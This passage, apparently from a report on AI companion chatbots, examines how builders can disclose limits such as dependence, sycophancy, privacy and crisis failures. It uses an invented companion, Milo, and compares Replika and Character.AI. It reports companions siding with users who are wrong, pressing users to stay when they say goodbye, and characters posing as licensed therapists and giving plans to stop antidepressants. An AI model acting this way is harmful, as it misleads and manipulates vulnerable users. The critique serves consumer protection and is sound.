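According to the summary in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people who bond with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and bond anyway. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could deepen the bond that lawmakers want it to weaken. It could also sadden someone who has nobody else. The gravest concern in the summary is that a suicidal user who is told her companion doesn't exist in this reality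 might want to leave it to join him. The summary cites a final message in which a young person who died by suicide expressed a wish of this kind.

Campos-Castillo doesn't want to abolish reminders, and told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that researchers urgently need to work out how to phrase and time them.

Interviews and chat logs support parts of the argument. A Replika user quoted in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) found it easier to confide in the companion because "she's just a bot" and wouldn't judge. In a conversation studied by Nguyen and colleagues, a user told a companion how sad it felt to be venting to an AI for lack of anyone else. These accounts show that people can have such feelings, but not that a notice causes them.

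Experimental results are mixed. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to the same chatbot twice, introduced once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote more to Sam and found him more comforting, even though most of them suspected he was a bot too. This counts against the idea that reminding people they are talking to a bot makes them confide more. However, the sample was small, the topics were fairly neutral, and people wrote more emotionally to D12.

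An AI label can also make a message feel less supportive. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which people found the same kind of message less empathic when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. But those studies compared AI with a human, and Ruth already knows Milo is an AI. In the warning-label experiment, where most participants presumably knew as well, the AI notice did not make people feel less cared for.

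There is fairly good evidence that reminders don't prevent attachment. The claim that they cause harm is plausible but untested, since none of these experiments examined whether a reminder distresses an isolated person who is attached to a companion. One young person's final message is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that a reminder contributed to the death.

One account suggests that the way a product gives a reminder may matter more than the fact it conveys. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. After an update, the companion became cooler and more distant. The user had always known that it wasn't human, but felt rejected and grieved for it. A reminder might feel like that if it came from Milo, but the same words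 probably wouldn't if they appeared as a line of text from the company at the top of the screen.

### How disclosure can make things worse

Research on human advisers gives the builder a different reason for caution. In an experiment published in 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 if the estimator did.

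Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration, so their estimates were higher than those of estimators who didn't know. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice. Others may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once people had been warned.

Once the app discloses that Milo often takes the user's side, the builder's staff may feel less guilty about the flaw and free to drop their plan to retrain him. To guard against this, the builder can set a limit on how often Milo may endorse users who are in the wrong. It can do this before anyone drafts the notice, and keep publishing the measured rate afterwards. If the rate rises once the notice is in place, the staff may be using the notice as an excuse not to fix the problem.

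Admitting a bias can also make an adviser seem more trustworthy. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) found that men with prostate cancer trusted surgeons more, and were more likely to choose surgery, when the surgeon had mentioned a bias towards operating. A companion's disclosure such as "I might be biased, Ruth, because I care about you" could easily have this effect, because it sounds candid and presents the warning as another sign of affection.

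Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) also found that people felt pressure to follow advice when the adviser made the disclosure in person, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. The company should therefore disclose the product's limits in the app's interface text, not in Milo's speech bubbles.

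### Choosing the moment

Before Ruth signs up, she needs to know that some users come to need Milo to cope, who can read her chats, and that the company may change him or close the app. These facts bear on whether she should start at all, and she can walk away easily because she isn't attached yet. But people hurry through sign-up screens, and a sentence about family quarrels means little to someone who isn't in one. She won't remember it by the night of the forgotten birthday. The builder should keep this screen short and leave the same text one tap away inside the app.

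The sentence about sycophancy should appear when Ruth asks for a verdict on a quarrel, before Milo answers. If it appears afterwards, she has already heard that she was right. But the banners in the warning-label experiment were on screen from the start and didn't reliably help, so good timing may not be enough.

The notice can also suggest ways for Ruth to reduce Milo's sycophancy. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask don't tell* that turning statements into questions reduces sycophancy. The app could therefore suggest that Ruth ask "Was it fair to cut my sister off?" instead of announcing that she has done it. It could also offer a button that makes Milo present her sister's side first. The experiments suggest that changing Milo's behavior in this way is more likely to work than only informing Ruth about him.

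Both features need software that recognises a quarrel, and it will sometimes fail. Ruth will learn to ignore a notice that pops up when she is describing an argument in a detective novel. If the notice appears for only some real quarrels, she might assume that Milo is impartial in the rest. The builder should measure both errors, and keep the sentence in the settings menu for the quarrels that the software misses.

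### A banner or an answer

A permanent banner suits one short fact that never changes, such as "Milo is an AI". People see banners. In the political experiment, 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards, though the label changed nothing else. But a banner has no room for the conditions that make a limitation disclosure accurate, and Ruth will stop noticing it within days.

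A good time to tell her more is when she asks. If she types "Are you just saying that because I want to hear it?", she wants to know and is already a little suspicious. As with privacy questions, the app should show a fixed answer from the company instead of Milo's own reply, and here that answer should include the test result. The builder should also try vague versions of the question and count how often Milo denies something the company has disclosed.

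### General or personal wording

Three possible notices for Ruth's quarrel show the range:

> AI companions can be sycophantic.

> In our tests, Milo took the user's side in about half the quarrels where independent readers thought the user was in the wrong. Before you decide, ask someone who knows you both.

> Milo has taken your side in all six quarrels you have told him about.

The general version uses a word many people don't know, and Ruth can easily assume it applies to other users or other companions. The version with the test result describes Milo and suggests what to do next. The personal version is the hardest to dismiss because it is about her own quarrels.

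It is also the riskiest of the three. To write it, the builder needs software that classifies Ruth's family disputes and keeps a tally, which some users would find more disturbing than the flattery. The privacy statement would have to mention the tally. The message could also mislead Ruth, because she may have been right all six times. A builder that wants to try personal notices should offer them only to users who ask, and should describe what Milo did without implying that Ruth was wrong.

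In any version of the disclosure, the builder should state how often a behavior happens, if it has the figure, instead of writing that it "may" happen. Users can't tell from "Milo may agree with you" whether he does it once a year or every day.

### How often to repeat it

Some state laws set the longest gap allowed between notices that the user is talking to an AI. A builder has to comply whether or not these notices work, but it can choose when to show other disclosures. If Ruth talks about a quarrel four nights a week, a notice each time would interrupt her more than 200 times a year. She would learn to dismiss it without reading it, and might then dismiss a more serious one too.

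No experiment settles how often a companion should show a disclosure. A reasonable starting point is to show the sycophancy notice the first time Ruth asks for a verdict, again when she mentions an irreversible step such as cutting someone off, and whenever a new version of Milo gets a noticeably different test result. People may get used to the notice more slowly if its layout varies. The builder should then check whether people still read it after a month, because an experiment with a single conversation can't measure that.

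### Children

A chatbot's style affects how close children feel to it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two short conversations to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. In both, a student complained that classmates had ignored her ideas, and the chatbot encouraged her to tell them how she felt. In one conversation, the chatbot said things like "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings and spoke in general terms about what helps students.

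On a five-point scale, the children rated the warm chatbot 3.62 for emotional closeness and the plainer one 2.83. They also trusted the warm one more. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in helpfulness, so they report that the children considered the two similarly helpful. That is a generous reading, since the average helpfulness scores were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust.

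Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 13.8% of children preferred the plain style, while 28.8% of parents preferred it for their children. Children who preferred the warm style had higher anxiety and stress and poorer family relationships than those who preferred the plain one. If a builder lets children choose the style, the more anxious children will therefore tend to choose the warm one.

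The children only read the conversations, and the two versions differed in many ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the sentence about feelings. It does suggest that a notice alone isn't enough. If a banner says Milo has no feelings while Milo tells a 13-year-old that he's proud of her, the builder has contradicted its own disclosure. For minors, the builder should change how Milo talks as well as the notice, and some states will soon require this.

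The notice should use words a child knows: "Milo is a computer program. He often says you're right, even when you're not. If it's a big problem, talk to an adult you trust too." The builder should test the wording with children of the age it is written for, with the children's agreement and their parents' permission. Parents can't replace children in these tests, because the two groups wanted different things.

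### People in crisis

When Milo's crisis protocol starts, the builder should suspend every notice the law doesn't require, because something like a statistic about quarrels is no use to someone who has just said she wants to die. She needs to know where she can get help now, what will happen if she asks for it, and whether anyone else will see what she has typed.

Laestadius wants researchers to find out when reminders should pause, but a builder in New York can't skip a notice that falls due during a crisis. The builder can, however, choose the notice's wording and placement. "You are not talking to a human" is abrupt at such a moment. The app could instead combine the disclosure with a referral by displaying "Milo is an AI. To talk to a person now, call or text 988." A lawyer should confirm that this wording meets the statute, and clinicians should review it with people who have been suicidal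 before it goes live.

### A test with four separate results

A builder needs to measure a notice's effects on comprehension, perception, behaviour and distress separately, because a notice can succeed on one and fail on another. Asking users only whether the notice was "helpful" will teach the builder almost nothing about whether it works.

To test the notice with the result about quarrels, the builder could randomly divide consenting adults into three groups. The first uses the ordinary Milo with only the AI notice that the law requires. The second uses the same Milo with the new notice added. The third sees only the legally required notice but talks to a version of Milo trained to be more candid. Each person must stay in the same group throughout, since someone who has seen the new notice can't forget it for the next conversation.

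Including a group that talks to the more candid Milo lets us compare the notice's effect with that of retraining, which the warning-label experiment did not allow. If people rated how right they were at 5.0 out of 7 after talking to the ordinary Milo, 4.9 with the notice and 4.0 with the candid version, the notice would have lowered the rating by a tenth as much as retraining did.

People can remember a notice without understanding it, so the builder should ask them to apply it: "Milo says you were right to stop speaking to your sister. How much does that tell you about whether you were right?" Before the main test, the builder can try this question on twenty people, let them answer in their own words, and rewrite the notice if several of them think it means that Milo gets facts wrong.

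**Perception.** Participants rate how much they trust Milo, how objective he seemed and how likely they are to come back. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) provides a six-question scale for how sycophantic a chatbot seems. Yu and Rau found that trust rises with validation up to a point and then falls, so a change in trust is hard to interpret without knowing how sycophantic participants thought Milo was.

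A test of a disclosure should measure behaviour, because people who can spot a trick in a quiz may not resist it in daily life. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) raise this problem with lessons on recognising manipulation in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Milo's builder should ask participants before and after the chat how far they think they were in the right in the quarrel. It should then ask them to write to the other person, and have raters who don't know the participants' groups mark whether each message admits any fault. Two weeks later, it can ask participants whether they sent the message. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that some effects of sycophancy appear only with repeated use, so at least part of the test should last that long.

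Measuring users' distress would test Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument. To detect an immediate reaction, the builder can ask a single question about how upset the person feels, before and shortly after the notice. For lasting effects, it can use established questionnaires on anxiety, stress and social isolation, such as adult versions of the PROMIS scales that Kim and colleagues used in their study of children. It should report the results for isolated people separately, since an average over all users could hide harm to the few who have nobody else.

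An independent ethics board should approve the plan. The builder should leave out anyone its crisis protocol has recently flagged, have a clinician on call, and decide beforehand what level of distress would stop the test. It should also choose its main measure of behaviour in advance, because with twenty measures and no real effect, on average one would look significant by chance.

### How many people the test needs

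The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Ibrahim and colleagues chose d = 0.15 for their labels, and Milo's builder could do the same.

Suppose each group has n people, and let the spread of individual scores be 1, so that d is simply the difference between the two averages. Chance alone will make the measured difference vary from one experiment to the next, with a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual convention, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 below its centre. So:

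d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0225 ≈ 697

That is about 700 people per group, the number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. Milo's three groups would need 2,100 people in total. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, the builder should start with 875 per group. Because the formula divides by d², detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or about 2,800 per group.

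A test needs fewer participants if it asks the same question before and after the chat. If the two answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first reduces the number needed to about (1 − r²) times the original. With r = 0.6, a test that would have needed 700 people per group needs about 450.

A small builder may not be able to recruit so many people, but it can still test comprehension, because twenty people are enough to reveal a badly misunderstood sentence. If it compares 50 people per group and finds no difference in behaviour, it has learned very little, because a test of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.56 standard deviations or larger.

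The calculation for distress is different because the builder hopes to find no increase. The builder should decide how large an increase it could tolerate and show that the data rule it out, rather than rely on a nonsignificant result, which a small test will usually produce anyway. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the two-sided form of this method to show that any effect of the AI label on persuasion was small. Ruling out an increase in distress of 0.15 takes about 550 people per group if the notice truly has no effect, using the one-sided value of 1.645 in place of 1.96.

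To draw separate conclusions about isolated users, the test needs 550 of them in each group. If they make up a tenth of Milo's users, an ordinary sample would need about 5,500 people per group to include that many, so the builder should recruit isolated users deliberately. Even then, averages can miss rare and severe reactions. If none of 700 people who see the notice reacts badly, the true rate could still be about 0.4%, or some 8,000 of Milo's 2 million weekly users. The builder should therefore introduce the notice gradually, watch for a rise in crisis alerts among people who receive it, and be ready to withdraw it.

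The four results can then guide different decisions. If people misunderstand the notice, the builder should rewrite it. If they understand it and trust Milo less but are just as sure that they were right, the notice may still be worth keeping because it is true and may lead some people to use Milo less, but the builder can't claim that it protects users from Milo's flattery. If the notice upsets isolated people, it is worth trying it at a calmer moment and testing it again before dropping it.

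## A complete disclosure, worked through

Milo's builder now has to combine its test results, privacy statement and plan for showing notices into one disclosure. Existing products have some wording worth copying and some mistakes that would be easy to repeat.

### Privacy promises and the policies behind them

Replika's *Privacy Policy* is in some ways a good disclosure. As of November 2026, it gave exact retention periods for text messages (24 months), photos, videos and voice messages (12 months) and the companion's memories (as long as the account exists). Replika also named Meta and Google as advertising partners and listed what they receive, including sign-ups, purchases and the amount paid. It promised never to give them users' conversations.

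Replika's advertising promised more than that. In its June 2026 App Store listing, Replika told people that their conversations were "not shared with any third parties". Under the November policy, Replika sends conversation data to outside companies whose AI models generate the replies. It promises to de-identify the data first, and its contracts forbid those companies to train on it. These protections matter, but the companies are still third parties. Replika may have changed its practice between June and November, but it had also told Apple, for the June listing's privacy label, that it might use contact information to track people across other companies' apps and websites.

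A similar problem appears on a help page from January 2026, where Replika assured users that their messages were "never read or responded to by people on Replika's behalf". The November policy, however, allows human review "where necessary" to detect a risk of serious harm. Replika may have meant only that no employee secretly writes the companion's replies, but someone deciding whether to confide would probably conclude that nobody reads her messages.

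Character.AI made much the same promise in its Google Play listing for *Character AI*, updated in May 2026, where it declared that it shared no data with third parties. Google doesn't count data sent to service providers as shared, so the declaration may have been technically correct. But according to an automated summary by Terms.Law (2026), the privacy policy in force that July let the company use chats to train its models and tailor advertising, with no general way to opt out of training. By the autumn, the company was trying to sell its users' chat histories.

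Replika's marketing and its policy conflict over what users may talk about. In the June listing, Replika invited users to discuss their relationships and "the thing you can't stop thinking about at 2am", and advertised a companion that remembers "your people, plans, and goals". Its policy forbids them to provide other people's personal data, or information about their own health, sex life or religious beliefs. Ruth would break these rules by mentioning her sister or her antidepressants. She would also have to make sure her sister received notice of the privacy policy. In July 2026, Replika described its product as offering "emotional support", which few people could get while obeying these rules. The rules therefore do little to protect users and mostly shift blame to them.

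### Notices that the product contradicts

On an undated help page, Replika tells users that the companion isn't sentient or a licensed professional, and warns that it may claim to be sentient. Replika also explains that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down teaches the companion "what you enjoy". This comes close to explaining sycophancy, but Replika doesn't warn users that they may enjoy being told they are right when they are wrong.

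One App Store reviewer wrote that their Replika had mentioned boredom and loneliness, and the reviewer asked the company to allow a second AI so that it wouldn't be alone. The review shows that a user can form a strong impression of the companion's feelings from the chat, whatever the company writes on its help page, but a single review can't show how often this happens.

Character.AI's notices are blunter. In January 2026, Hengesbach and Winters reported that a line below the text box in every chat told users that the character was AI and to treat everything it said as fiction. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded almost the same words in Character.AI's terms of service that May. Therapist characters also came with a notice that they were not "a real person or licensed professional", but it disappeared once the user started chatting, and one such character's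 profile described it as "a licensed therapist".

Like Ruth, the test user in that study was unhappy with an antidepressant. Two of the five characters first warned against stopping it without a doctor's help and later gave a plan for doing so. One of them gave its warning at the 68th message and its plan 29 messages later, then suggested forgetting the professional advice "for a moment". Character.AI's rules forbid creators from making characters that give medical advice. The screen showed the fiction notice, but it's hard to see how someone asking about real tablets could treat the answer as fiction.

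Character.AI also sent follow-up emails that looked as if they came from the character. The company told users that "Therapy bot" had sent a message, but the emails contained only a button leading back to the chat. A label like the one suggested for Milo's goodnight messages would make the emails' purpose clear.

### Wellness apps and general assistants

Menthra, a small wellness app, asks users to acknowledge that its characters are AI and not licensed therapists, and that the app is not an emergency service. Its *AI Interaction & Crisis Disclaimer Acknowledgement* (2026) has a version number and a date, and explains why the company asks for the acknowledgement. Milo's builder should copy all three features. The version number and date would let a user who later complains establish which text she saw.

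Haran and colleagues found that Woebot, whose app closed in June 2025, advertised annual outside assessments of its privacy practices without making clear who carried them out. A claim like that reassures users, but they have no way to check it.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results on sycophancy or emotional reliance, but mostly in blog posts and technical documents. Someone asking ChatGPT about a quarrel is unlikely to have read them. Information about how these products make money can be just as hard to find. OpenAI published its *Ad Tools Terms* in November 2026 for companies that use its advertising tools. The Keyword, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI has turned marketing cookies on by default and shares limited user identifiers with advertising partners. People who started using ChatGPT before it had ads may not know this.

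Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) is a good example of how to announce changes. It summarises what changed on 8 July and which Claude accounts the changes affect, so users don't have to compare two long policies. They may still need to read the full policy for retention periods. King and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that some of the six developers they studied keep chats indefinitely.

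The table compares four products. The Character.AI reminder comes from TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Replika's crisis advice is to leave the app and call emergency services. It comes from an undated Replika help page that includes no hotline number. Woebot's entries are based on what Haran and colleagues reported in January 2026.

| Product | Dependence | Sycophancy | Privacy | Failure modes | Commercial interest |
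|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Meant to complement relationships, not replace them (July 2026) | Reactions teach it what users enjoy (undated) | "Not shared" in the listing (June 2026); sent to AI suppliers under the policy (November 2026) | May say untrue things; not for crises (undated) | Advertising partners named (November 2026) |
| Character.AI | Reminder after an hour (December 2024) | Absent from both chat notices (January 2026) | Chats may train models and tailor advertising (July 2026) | "Treat everything it says as fiction" (May 2026) | Paid plan removes pop-up advertisements (January 2026) |
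| Woebot | A supplement to care, not a replacement | Not assessed | Some de-identified chats used for training | Unsuitable for crises; no accuracy figures | No data sold or shared for advertising |
| ChatGPT | Estimate of users with heightened attachment, in a company post (October 2025) | Explanation of the GPT-4o update, in a company post (May 2025) | Limited identifiers shared with advertising partners (2026) | Test scores in technical documents (September 2026) | Terms for advertisers (November 2026) |

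### Before sign-up: 61 words

This example disclosure covers Milo, a text companion made by Larkmoor. The company, its terms and all its results are invented. Milo is for adults who pay a monthly subscription. It works in English and Spanish, keeps notes about each user and sends a message every evening. It runs on a model rented from Northgate AI, and the current version, Milo 4.2, came out on 1 October 2026.

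Ruth would see this before creating an account:

> Milo is an AI character, not a person. Some users come to need his help to cope. He often takes your side when you're wrong. He sometimes misses signs of a crisis. Our staff read some of the chats that our software flags. We earn more if you stay subscribed. We may change or close Milo. Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

California requires the final sentence, even though Larkmoor admits only adults. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's AI notice must be "clear and conspicuous" where it applies, so Larkmoor shows the text on the sign-up screen rather than behind a link. The text leaves out percentages and retention periods, which Ruth can find one tap away.

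### The one-page account

Larkmoor's draft of the longer account still contains one bad sentence, which a reviewer ought to catch:

> **About Milo 4.2 (1 December 2026)** Milo is an AI character who writes what a caring friend might write. We have no good evidence that he feels anything. Talking to an AI companion can ease loneliness for a while, but we haven't tested whether Milo has a lasting effect. Some people come to need Milo to cope. This is more common among people who chat for a long time each day or use AI mainly to manage their feelings, but researchers don't know how much the chatting causes it. If you lose sleep or cancel plans to chat, or you try to cut down and can't, we suggest telling someone you trust. In our tests, Milo took the user's side in about half of the quarrels where independent readers thought the user was in the wrong. He gets only your account, so we suggest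 talking to someone who knows you both before you do something you can't undo. Milo is not a therapist or a crisis service. In October, he failed to offer proper help in 4 of 200 short test conversations about suicide and 12 of 200 long ones. He missed hints more often than plain statements. **In the US, you can call or text 988 at any time.** We advise against changing your medication because of something Milo tells you. Your chats are not confidential in the way therapy is. Software scans them all, and our safety staff read some that it flags. Northgate AI, which runs Milo's model, keeps your messages for up to 30 days. We train AI on your chats only if you turn that on, and we give advertisers nothing about you. We erase deleted chats within 30 days, and from backups within 90. A court can make us keep chats or hand them over. If we sell the company, we will transfer your chats to the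 buyer only if you agree, unless a bankruptcy court overrules this. We earn more when you keep your subscription. Milo's evening messages are automatic and meant to bring you back, but you can turn them off in Settings. Milo rarely presses you to stay when you say goodbye. We may change Milo's personality or close the app. We will give you 60 days' notice and a copy of your chats. Dana Whitlock, our head of safety, is responsible for this page, and you can write to her from Settings.

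The account gives Ruth something to do about most of the risks.

### The technical annex

The annex is for auditors, journalists and users who want to check the figures. It starts with the results.

| Test | Version and date | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sided with users who were in the wrong | 4.2, 12 November 2026 | 188 of 400 (47%) | 42% to 52% |
| Sided with users who were in the right | 4.2, 12 November 2026 | 376 of 400 (94%) | 91% to 96% |
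| Failed to offer proper help, short crisis conversations | 4.2, October 2026 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1% to 5% |
| Failed to offer proper help, long crisis conversations | 4.2, October 2026 | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3% to 10% |
| Pressed the user to stay after a goodbye | 4.0, May 2026 | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3% to 10% |

Notes on methods and gaps follow:

> We ran every test in the ordinary app, in English, using new accounts with no saved memories. Results may differ for people who have used Milo for months. We have not tested him in Spanish.
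>
> **Quarrels.** Outside judges decided who was in the wrong, and trained raters marked the replies. In the first test, we counted 60 evasive replies as not siding with the user. If we left them out, the rate would be 55%.
>
> **Crises.** Clinicians wrote the conversations and graded each one as a whole. Half contained only hints, and these accounted for 13 of the 16 failures. All 16 were missing or incomplete referrals. Milo never encouraged suicide, supplied a method or discouraged anyone from getting help. With no such case in 400 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The gap between short and long conversations is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of just under 4. Long conversations are probably worse, but we can't say by how much.
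>
> **Dependence.** We have not measured dependence among Milo's users. Our statement about who is most at risk comes from studies of other chatbots by Fang and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues.
>
> **Deletion.** On 20 October, we deleted a test chat containing a unique phrase. After 30 days, we and Northgate found no copy outside our backups. We will check those on 18 January 2027.
>
> **This disclosure.** Of 20 adults who read the sentence about quarrels, 17 explained it correctly. We have not shown that reading it makes anyone less likely to be swayed by Milo.

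The note about the disclosure itself matters because without it, a company could present the page as a safety measure, a claim the warning-label experiment doesn't support. The note on dependence is equally important because without it, readers could mistake a summary of outside research for a study of Milo.

### Replies to three questions

Ruth may never open the one-page account, but she may well ask Milo about his limits. For three common questions, the app shows a fixed reply from Larkmoor in a plain box that doesn't look like one of Milo's messages. If Milo's crisis protocol is running, it takes priority over these replies.

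When she asks "Do you love me?", the box reads:

> Milo is an AI character written to sound caring. We have no good evidence that he feels love or anything else. Many people grow fond of him, and there's nothing wrong with that. You can keep chatting.

Larkmoor doesn't claim to have proved that Milo feels nothing, and it doesn't scold Ruth, who almost certainly knew Milo was an AI before she asked. Milo's next message must not undo the disclosure. If Milo continues with "Don't listen to them, I adore you", Ruth will reasonably conclude that the box is a legal formality.

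For "Is this private?", the app checks Ruth's settings before it answers:

> This chat isn't private in the way therapy is. We store it and software scans it. Our safety staff may read it if the software flags it. Northgate AI keeps a copy for up to 30 days. A court could make us hand over the chat. You have AI training turned off. You can delete this chat from the menu, but some copies will remain for up to 90 days.

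The sentence about training is more useful than a description of the default, because Ruth may have changed the setting months ago and forgotten.

For "Are you just agreeing with me?", the reply is:

> He might be. In our tests, he took the user's side in about half the quarrels where independent readers thought the user was in the wrong. We can't tell whether he's doing it now. You can tap here to hear how the other person might see it, or ask someone who knows you both.

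The button gives Ruth a way to act on her suspicion while she still has it.

Larkmoor should test each reply with many phrasings, in both languages and late in long conversations.

### A checklist for reviewers

Haran and colleagues' checklist for mental health chatbots uses yes-or-no items, but when they applied it to Woebot, they found that transparency didn't fit that format well. They suggest rating such qualities from 1 to 5. For a disclosure, writing down the evidence for each sentence would be better, since no one can tell from a score of 4 what to fix.

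Their checklist also recommends reply delays that imitate natural conversation. Hengesbach and Winters, by contrast, criticise Character.AI's three moving dots as misleading because nobody is typing. A reviewer of Milo should treat features that make it seem human as something to disclose or remove, not as points in its favour.

Someone judging Larkmoor's disclosure could work through five checks:

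1. For each sentence, ask for the test, contract or study that supports it, and check that it covers the current version. Delete any sentence for which nobody can produce evidence.
2. Use an ordinary account to ask Milo about each claim, once at the start and again after 100 messages. Compare the disclosure with the app-store listing, advertisements, help pages and emails as well.
3. Check every age group and language that the product serves. A translated disclosure needs its own readers to test it, and the translated chatbot needs its own results.
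4. Find the named person responsible, and confirm that she approved the final text and has the power to delay a release.
5. Look for a written list of events that force an update, with a deadline for each, and check whether any has happened since the date on the page.

Larkmoor should run new tests before it releases a new model, persona or memory feature. If Northgate changes the model without warning, Larkmoor should mark its figures as out of date that day and repeat the tests within two weeks. It should tell users before any new company receives their data or any existing one keeps it for longer. Whitlock should review the page every six months, and immediately after a serious incident, a change in the law or the start of talks to sell the company. These deadlines are suggestions, but a builder that sets none can leave old figures up indefinitely.

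### Repairing one sentence

The bad sentence in the draft is "Milo rarely presses you to stay when you say goodbye."

The evidence is the May test, in which Milo did so in 12 of 200 goodbyes. At that rate, someone who says goodbye once a night would get about 22 appeals a year, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 37. Ruth might not call that rare. The test also used Milo 4.0, so the release of 4.2 in October should have triggered a new test.

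Next, suppose the reviewer says goodbye 20 times from an account with several months of memories, and three of those times Milo presses her to stay. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate a rate, and three appeals could easily occur by chance if the true rate is 6%. But the result is a good reason to repeat the full test with long-standing accounts.

The translator of the Spanish page wrote "casi nunca" ("almost never"), which is stronger than "rarely", although nobody has tested Milo in Spanish. When the reviewer asks who approved the sentence, she learns that the marketing team added it after Whitlock had signed off on the page.

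A repaired version would be:

> In tests in May, an earlier version of Milo pressed the user to stay after 12 of 200 goodbyes. We haven't tested the current version, or any version in Spanish. If Milo does this to you, you can close the app without replying.

The new wording gives the count and makes clear that it is old. The last two sentences are for users who feel guilty about leaving. Whitlock should approve the text in both languages and set a date for the new test. If Milo 4.2 still pleads with users who try to leave, Larkmoor should retrain it to stop.

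## Arguments for and against making disclosure mandatory

Larkmoor published most of its disclosure voluntarily. A rival could release a similar companion with an AI notice, a crisis protocol and the statement about minors that California requires, and tell users nothing about flattery or dependence. Legislators could require every builder to publish the same information as Larkmoor. The case for this requirement is much stronger for some limitations than for others, and it changes when the user is a child.

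### What a mandate could achieve

Builders can learn things about their products that users can't. Larkmoor can test Milo on 400 quarrels and trace a message through its servers, while Ruth sees only what Milo writes to her. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, makes this point about social media, where leaks and whistleblowers' reports indicated that companies knew their engagement features were profitable but bad for users. US senators Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff had a similar concern about chatbots. In October 2025 they asked the FTC to examine whether companies disclose the limits of their safeguards, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*.

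But builders often don't know either, and a law that makes them disclose only what they know gives them a reason not to look. Legislators would have to require testing as well. Outsiders can also learn much about a chatbot's behaviour without the builder's help, as De Freitas and colleagues did by testing how six apps responded when users said goodbye. However, outsiders can't see how long a supplier keeps messages or which employees have opened them.

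Another argument for mandatory disclosure is that users should be able to give informed consent, as patients do before an operation, because a companion can carry emotional risks that a new user doesn't expect. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, argue that an AI notice alone doesn't give people the understanding they need. They commend a North Carolina bill, SB 624, which would require companions to disclose that they are statistical models without emotions such as love, and would then require users to confirm that they understood.

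One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient faces most of the danger on a known day, whereas Ruth signs up before she is attached to Milo and her risk grows over months. Her consent in January is weak evidence of what she would accept in July. The bill's text also concerns what Milo is, which Ruth already knows, and Frei and Sparzynski concede that knowing a chatbot is artificial can make people trust it and confide in it more. Consent works better for decisions that Ruth makes at a definite moment, such as whether Larkmoor may train on her chats or pass them to a buyer.

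A builder can also lose customers by disclosing its product's limits. In the warning-label experiment, people who saw the sycophancy label were slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. If Larkmoor warns its users and its rival doesn't, some may leave for a product that flatters them just as much. A law requiring both companies to warn users would remove that disadvantage.

A well-known economic argument against a mandate, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out in 1981, is that builders will disclose without one because users draw conclusions from silence. Suppose five AI companions side with the user in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of quarrels in which the user is wrong. If no builder publishes its rate, users assume each companion's rate is the average, 50%, so the builders at 10% and 30% gain by publishing. Users then assume that the silent ones average 70%, so the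 builder at 50% publishes too, and after that the one at 70%. Only the builder at 90% stays silent, and users can infer its rate.

This works only if users notice when a builder discloses nothing and assume the worst. In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information. It also requires builders to use the same test. Larkmoor's rate depends on how it counts evasive replies, and a rival could write easier quarrels for its test. The market has no common test, and a law requiring a common warning wouldn't create one.

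Finally, published figures can be useful even if Ruth never reads them. A psychologist whose patient mentions Milo could look up how often he misses hints of suicide. A journalist could compare him with other companions, and a regulator could see whether he was getting worse. But builders may improve the figure without improving the product. If the law required only a count of crisis referrals, a builder could raise it by giving every sad user a hotline number. The figures would need a common method, and some test conversations would have to stay secret.

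### The general case against mandated disclosure

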